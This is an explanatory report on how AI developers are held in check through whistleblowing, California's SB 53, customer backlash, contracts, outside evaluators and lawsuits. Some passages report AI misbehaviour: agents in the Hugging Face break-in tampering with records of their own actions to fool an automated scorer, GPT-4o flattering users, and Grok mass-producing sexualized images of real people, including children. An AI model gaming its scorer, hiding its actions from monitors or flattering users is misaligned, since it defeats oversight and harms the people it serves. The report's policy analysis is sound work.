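In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was.

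The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

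The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other. A company may reasonably protect some secrets, and a researcher could break a rule about them while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was clear or the punishment fair without knowing what the three shared.

But other employees cannot judge this either, and the next person an evaluator questions may answer less frankly. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing any secrets if it let someone independent examine the case and publish a conclusion.

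Anthropic has a written policy that lets staff report suspected breaches of its safety rules and promises not to retaliate against them. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally about a possible breach. This makes it clearer how staff can raise objections, though the company still decides what to do about them.

### Legal force for voluntary promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

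A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest developer that counts as large, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

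The law's main innovation is that a company can be penalized for breaking its own rules. Previously, a developer that quietly skipped a promised test would have risked only embarrassment. The law does not require anyone to approve a release.

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least kept their SB 53 documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its framework under the law. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy might therefore face no penalty, unless it had misled the public about what it was doing.

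SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so the protection would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR.

After a year, many basic questions about SB 53 are still open. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. California trusts companies to design their own safeguards, and officials check what the companies say about them. New York and Illinois have adopted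 similar laws.

The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since taken a job at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. This is a reason to be slightly cautious about the report's praise for the law, but less so about its criticisms.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why incident reporting needs attention, because a lawyer could argue either way about whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. Most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.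 OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions, but METR found they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be deceiving people.

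## Customers and public reaction as a check: GPT-4o and Grok

A company may also change a model because users complain, even when no law or company policy requires it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within five days of starting to release it, because the model had begun to flatter users. Public reaction was a much weaker check at the end of that year, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make huge numbers of sexualized images of real people. X took two weeks to forbid the images, and Grok continued to make them outside X. Unlike the OpenAI customers whom GPT-4o flattered, most of the people in Grok's images had not asked the chatbot for anything.

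### Five days in April 2025

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o praised people too much, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

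Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

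Users reacted first. OpenAI had already restored the old version when Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote on Wednesday that several journalists had been in touch about the story. OpenAI's account mentions no regulator. This is good evidence that users caused the withdrawal, although OpenAI also cites internal signals and does not separate their effect from that of the complaints. Withdrawing the update was also easy, since OpenAI had a working older version to go back to.

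OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when trials with users go well. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' views and to let volunteers try some models early. In effect, OpenAI had concluded that customers' reactions in a short trial are a poor guide to whether a model is good for them.

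Customer feedback helped cause the fault in April and later helped correct it. The thumbs-up button records only whether someone liked one answer. A person who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the idea is brilliant and press the button, then realize after a weekend of such answers that the praise is worthless.

Users don't always object to a model that may be bad for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, and some users preferred GPT-4o's writing, so the protests do not prove that they wanted a harmful product. But some had become emotionally attached to the model, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep it available whether or not the attachment was good for them. Families of some ChatGPT users have since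 sued the company.

### Counting Grok's images

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. Anyone on X could ask Grok's account to edit a photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests surged on December 31, 2025, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

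Conger and colleagues report that The New York Times ran 525,000 of these images through one AI model to find those showing women and another to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analyzed a random sample of 20,000 images, including images of men and children. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period gives about three million sexualized images. The Center defined "sexualized" broadly, to include people in swimwear or underwear.

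The Center's sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is stronger than the sample supports, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the Center did not apply a legal test to each image.

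Neither method established whether the person in an image was real or had consented. If only a tenth of the images in the newspaper's lower estimate showed real women who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites devoted to fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

### What moved X and xAI

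X first blamed its users, warning in early January that it would penalize anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 6, X's head of product said that engagement over the previous days had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and they may not explain the record, but X wasn't losing its audience over them.

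On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Victims and journalists had been complaining for days, and the British regulator, Ofcom, had also contacted X. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* is a reply to a request for information received on January 7, and that request already mentions the regulator's "urgent contact" with X. Because so many people objected in the same week, it is impossible to tell from the order of events whose objection mattered.

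Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X tightened its rules to bar all users from asking Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun inquiries, and SpaceDaily reported that several countries banned Grok.

Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026) reports that xAI said it stops users from making such images in jurisdictions where they are illegal. This suggests that the law mattered more than customers' opinions, since a company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the restriction to those jurisdictions.

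The clearest link between pressure and a change involves Apple. Apps need Apple's approval to appear in its App Store, so the store works as a private approval system. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that in January Apple rejected an update to the Grok app as an inadequate fix and warned that it might remove the app. It accepted a second version. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* adds that Apple had found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines. Apple said nothing publicly, and its actions became known only through a letter it later sent to three US senators.

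Apple had commercial reasons to act, because it tells customers and courts that its store is safer than downloading apps elsewhere. Three senators made this point when they asked Apple and Google to remove both apps, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Apple's threat is therefore good evidence that a powerful business partner can force a change, but it is hard to say how firm Apple would have been without politicians watching.

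| Step | Who had already reacted | Support for a causal link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, April 27–29, 2025 | Users | Good: OpenAI cites their feedback |
| OpenAI announces new release checks, May 2, 2025 | Users and journalists | Fair: OpenAI presents them as lessons from the failure |
| X limits Grok's images to paying users, January 8, 2026 | Victims, journalists and officials | Poor: they all reacted within days of each other |
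| X bars images of real people in revealing clothing, January 14 | The same groups, with a formal investigation open | Fair for legal pressure, poor for any one regulator |
| xAI submits a second Grok update, January | Apple | Good: Apple had rejected the first |

None of these steps ended the problem. Conger and colleagues found that the January rules on X did not cover Grok's own app and website. On X, Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In February, Reuters found that Grok would sexualize pictures of people even after a user warned that the people shown had not consented. In April, NBC News found Grok still publicly posting sexualized images of actors and pop stars, and in June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported similar material.

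Some of the victims were ordinary X users, so they were customers in a sense. A ChatGPT user can escape flattery by switching to a rival, but leaving X would not have helped these victims, because other people could still upload their photos.

### The regulators' slower work

The formal investigations have so far produced little. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Ofcom called X's January changes a "welcome development" but kept its case open. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X to investigate. Ofcom then announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts.

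Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October the regulator had still reached no finding on the images. But it had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's intervention clearly led to the correction, though the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom's power to fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue probably helped.

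In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. X had published three annual reports under this law, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This review failed for much the same reason as New York's hiring audits, since the company decided what to include. The European Commission had still not concluded its investigation of X when the EU's new ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the one it had.

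### What investors and advertisers did

Investors do not appear in the timeline of January's restrictions. xAI's shares did not trade publicly, so its managers had no falling share price to react to. In April SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, prepared to sell shares to the public and warned in its prospectus that inquiries into the images could lead to lawsuits and the loss of some markets. SpaceX thus presented the harm to investors as a legal risk, and they would have had less reason to care about it if no government had been investigating.

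SpaceX also set aside more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). This sum probably covers other disputes too, but even if it were all for Grok, it would be about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX was seeking. One investor group wrote to object to the prospectus, but its complaints, as described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, were about staff departures and the value of xAI's assets.

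Advertisers could have acted faster. SpaceX told investors in June that X's advertisers generally have no long-term commitments and can stop spending at any time. It is unclear whether any of them left over Grok's images.

### Share prices after AI incidents

For companies whose shares do trade, researchers can measure investors' reactions to an incident with an event study. They use past trading to predict a share's return from the return of the whole market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a share falls 3% on a day when the model predicts a 1% fall, its abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these differences over the days around the incident.

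*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applied this method to five American firms and found an average short-term loss of 21.04%. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. An average of five firms can depend on one or two of them. If two firms had lost 50% and the other three 2%, the average would be about the same. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so some may have been in trouble already. Researchers who study cyberattacks have hundreds of cases and still disagree about whether the average attack lowers a company's share price.

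Most AI incidents never affect the stock market. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 and found that 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. In some of these, nobody had identified the company responsible, but others involved private companies. OpenAI alone had links to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

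Registered companies must warn investors about risks that could affect the business. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before or soon after 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This fits the idea that companies tell investors about a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. The researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

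Customer reactions are also a weaker signal when a company is large or growing quickly. One misleading answer from Google has a trivial effect on Alphabet's revenue. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a chatbot gains 5% more users in a month but loses 1% because of a safety failure, its total still rises by about 4%, and its managers can easily conclude that nothing much went wrong.

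### Where customers do better than rules

The GPT-4o case is still a strong argument for relying on customers when they can see the fault themselves. OpenAI reversed the update before most regulators could have opened an investigation. A government reviewer would probably not have caught the problem beforehand, because no rulebook defined excessive flattery and OpenAI's own tests, written by people who knew the model well, did not detect it.

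Publicity can extend this effect to faults that individual customers cannot see. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier audit that named companies whose AI systems worked worse for some groups than for others. The companies then narrowed the gaps, although no regulator had ordered them to.

Business buyers are probably the most demanding customers. Before signing a contract for a coding agent, a bank can ask for evidence that the agent is secure. It has engineers who can judge that evidence, and it spends enough for the developer to care. The bank's customers benefit too, although they never chose the agent. This pressure affects only companies that want such buyers, and SpaceX told investors it had few customers for its AI products compared with some rivals.

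## Contracts between AI companies, buyers and outside assessors

A bank that asks a developer for proof that a coding agent is secure can also write the developer's answer into the contract, so that the developer owes the bank money if the answer is false. The parties can agree on terms for risks that no law covers. But the side with more bargaining power usually writes most of the terms, and neither side has to consider the interests of people outside the contract.

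### What the clauses do

A water utility might buy an AI controller that doses chlorine. The vendor might give a warranty, a promise about the product, for instance that the controller will sound an alarm within a minute of a sensor failure. A use restriction limits what the buyer may do, for instance by barring the utility from running the controller with no operator on duty. An audit right lets the utility inspect the vendor's test records.

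An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims that other people bring against the buyer. A liability cap limits how much the vendor has to pay. Termination clauses specify when either side may end the contract and sometimes who pays for switching vendors.

According to a model set of AI terms in Business Law Today (2024), warranties give the buyer a remedy when a system doesn't perform as promised, while indemnities protect the buyer from certain liability costs. Both apply only after something has gone wrong. Audit and termination rights can take effect earlier. A right to withhold payment until the system passes a test is in effect a small, private approval requirement.

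### What AI vendors usually offer

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published through Stanford Law School, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary software rented online (software as a service).

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Software as a service |
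|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Gives the vendor broad rights to use customer data | 92% | 63% |

Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" and does not say how many there were or how TermScout chose them. If there were 50, the 95% confidence interval around 88% would run from about 76% to 94%, so AI vendors might cap their liability no more often than other software companies do. Chance would be a less likely explanation for the shortage of warranties. Mack also writes that AI vendors' caps are often below industry norms, but gives no amounts.

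A vendor has to obey the law whether or not its contract requires it to. The missing commitment still matters, because without it a customer who gets into trouble over the vendor's breach may have no claim against the vendor. For example, an employer fined over a biased hiring tool might have to pay the whole fine itself. Only 33% of the AI vendors offered to indemnify customers against claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property, one of the more familiar risks in software. Large customers can probably negotiate better terms.

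### What a cap leaves for the injured

Most software-as-a-service contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)*. Suppose the utility pays $60,000 a year for its controller. A sensor fails, the controller underdoses, and people fall ill. The utility pays $3m to residents and spends another $1m flushing the pipes and supplying bottled water. The vendor could have reduced the chance of this accident by five percentage points with a $50,000 test.

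| Terms | Utility recovers under the contract | Vendor's expected saving from the test |
|---|---|---|
| No warranty that covers the fault | $0 | $0 |
| Warranty, with a cap of 12 months' fees | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| The same, plus an uncapped indemnity for residents' claims | $3.06m | $153,000 |
| Warranty with no cap | $4m | $200,000 |

With the usual liability cap, the utility recovers 1.5% of its loss and the vendor has no financial reason to run the test. The cap weakens a rich vendor's incentive as much as an inability to pay damages would.

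Liability caps are reasonable in many contracts. A vendor that earns $60,000 a year from a customer will not accept a possible loss of $4m without charging much more. The utility would do better to pay for the test, which costs $50,000 and is worth $200,000 to it. But it will do so only if it knows that dead sensors are a danger and expects the residents to hold it responsible.

A resident who falls ill usually gets nothing under this contract, not even a share of the $60,000. Residents did not sign it, and standard terms commonly say that only the two parties can enforce the contract. An indemnity may help residents indirectly by giving the utility more money to pay them. If a resident sues the vendor for negligence, the claim falls under accident law rather than the contract, and the cap doesn't limit it because the resident never agreed to the cap.

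### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

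Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defense contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon argues that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add rules of its own. Its central point, as Eastman (2026) summarizes it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a good argument, partly because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It is especially good when a restriction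 is vague. For example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can approve the shot. If the contract doesn't make clear whether that counts as a fully autonomous weapon, somebody has to interpret it, and the Pentagon doesn't want to consult a company's lawyers during an attack.

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by saying that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Manufacturers routinely say what their products are unsafe for, and they often know this better than the buyer does. Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers, and AI could combine these into detailed profiles of millions of people. Whether to allow that is a political question on which an AI company has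 no special expertise, but a company may still decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to.

Neither side's argument explains why the Pentagon needed more than a right to cancel. It could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as a utility would. Courts have disagreed about its decisions to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation "illegal and baseless" and an act of unlawful retaliation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court as finding "ample support" for it. The panel delayed the effect of its decision,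 and Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown.

### The agreement OpenAI signed instead

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The agreement allowed use of the system for all lawful purposes. Its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly referred to existing law and Pentagon policy. Many people objected that such limits added little, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers.

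OpenAI therefore obtained much of what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. The limit on weapons is weaker because it depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI also kept some technical control by running the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. This control may matter more than the contract's wording, since outsiders cannot see how the military uses a model on classified work.

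If the Pentagon broke the agreement, OpenAI's main remedy would be to stop supplying it. That would be an ordinary commercial decision with most customers, but OpenAI has known since February that a company in a dispute with the Pentagon can also lose the Pentagon's contractors as customers. The federal government can restrict a company's models too, as it did with the June export controls on Anthropic.

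Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from uses that the company considered dangerous, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from other suppliers. A supplier's limit changes what a powerful buyer does only if the other good suppliers insist on similar limits. The clearest change in this case was the amendment to OpenAI's contract, which probably resulted more from public criticism than from OpenAI's bargaining power.

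### Federal purchasing terms

Civilian agencies buy AI under rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Under its April 2025 memo M-25-22, agencies are to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and that make it easier to change vendors. A companion memo, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet its minimum requirements, which include testing a system before use, and they must stop using systems that do not meet them. These requirements can block a system's use, and they protect third parties such as benefit applicants. But the agency judges its own system, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

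Another memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". It tells agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Few private customers get a termination clause that strong. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, proposed a clause that would let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose, much as the Pentagon had demanded.

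These terms protect the government's data, its freedom to use what it buys and its view of neutrality. They offer much less protection against hacking or AI agents that escape from a test. A buyer this large could, for example, refuse to buy from any developer that runs its agents unmonitored, which would also benefit other customers.

### From approval to redaction

Outside assessors need contracts because they can see only what the AI company agrees to show them. The company owns the models, the records and the building.

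Until recently, companies also controlled what assessors could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, and whatever they discovered using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers and said that payment never depended on the results, but it could still block publication of unfavorable results by withholding approval.

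The Hugging Face break-in put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI to accept more outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

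Anthropic has since given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce has described its terms in the most detail.

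| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, including of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by models |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |
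| Publication | No veto, but redactions | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

METR's first assessment shows what effect an outside assessor can have without a veto. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding alarmed people who fear AI will soon build better AI by itself, and some called for new regulation.

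METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and perhaps a safety reason, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it.

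METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under terms like OpenAI's in 2025, a company could have prevented METR from publishing that assessment. The disagreement had no contractual consequence because Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

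### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

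Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under other terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The quoted terms also prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and allow Apollo to tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

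An assessor looking for warnings that failed to reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, needs casual conversations and old messages more than another copy of the model, though a company with several outside teams in its offices has good reason to worry about leaks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent it from reaching a definite answer.

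The restriction on internal models may be the most serious. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could not publish the result. It could only include it in the full version of its report, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, differ from these. METR will set its own priorities, within agreed limits, as it looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work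 could lead to more fixes than the other three assessments, but it is the least independent of the four.

### How an assessor's contract could become a gate

Under all these agreements, the company can proceed regardless of what the assessor finds. To make the assessor's approval a requirement, a contract would need a clause forbidding a named activity, such as releasing a model or letting it use tools inside the company, until the assessor confirms that the company has met a stated condition. The company would also have to give up the right to end the agreement or reduce the assessor's access while a decision was pending. A third party, perhaps a regulator or a large customer, would need the power to enforce the clause, because the company and the assessor could otherwise agree to change it.

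Each agreement lacks something different. Anthropic could let METR decide whether a model has crossed the early-warning threshold, and promise specific safeguards whenever METR says it has. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, so Transluce's agreement could require the committee to do so until it has received and answered the full report. That requirement would also have to cover models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo would need a rule that counts refused access as a failed assessment, since OpenAI could otherwise pass by withholding the access Apollo needs.

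METR's agreement with OpenAI would need to require OpenAI to pause the training run at certain points until METR has examined the latest version of the model. Goodfire should probably not have the power to hold up training, because it would be judging repairs it had helped make.

The conditions would be hard to write. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra works at METR, which would gain influence if assessors had veto power, so this caution is somewhat more credible. Without an agreed test, nobody could show that an assessor with a veto had made a mistake.

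A narrower condition for approval, such as requiring monitoring software to run on every test in which agents use tools, could avoid much of this difficulty. An assessor could check this from the company's records without having to predict what a model might do. OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on the tests that led to the break-in.

Companies would still choose who assesses them, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on site. Refusing payment helps reduce that incentive, and METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it relies on those companies for free use of their models and for permission to come in.

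## Lawsuits and insurance

People can sue an AI company even if they have no contract with it. Since 2024, bereaved families, state governments and a nonprofit have sued AI companies in US courts. None of the cases described here had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the pressure on developers has come from publicity, legal costs, settlements and the fear of losing.

### Chatbots and self-harm

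Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In a filing attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers describe her suit as the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company.

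In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed claims about defects in the app's design, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but other developers still cannot tell how much they might have to pay over a similar death.

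The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* dates his last conversation with ChatGPT to April 11, the day he died. To avoid conflicting rulings, a judge joined the suit with 11 others in February 2026 and paused them all until a single judge could take over. The Raines, whose case was the oldest, had opposed this.

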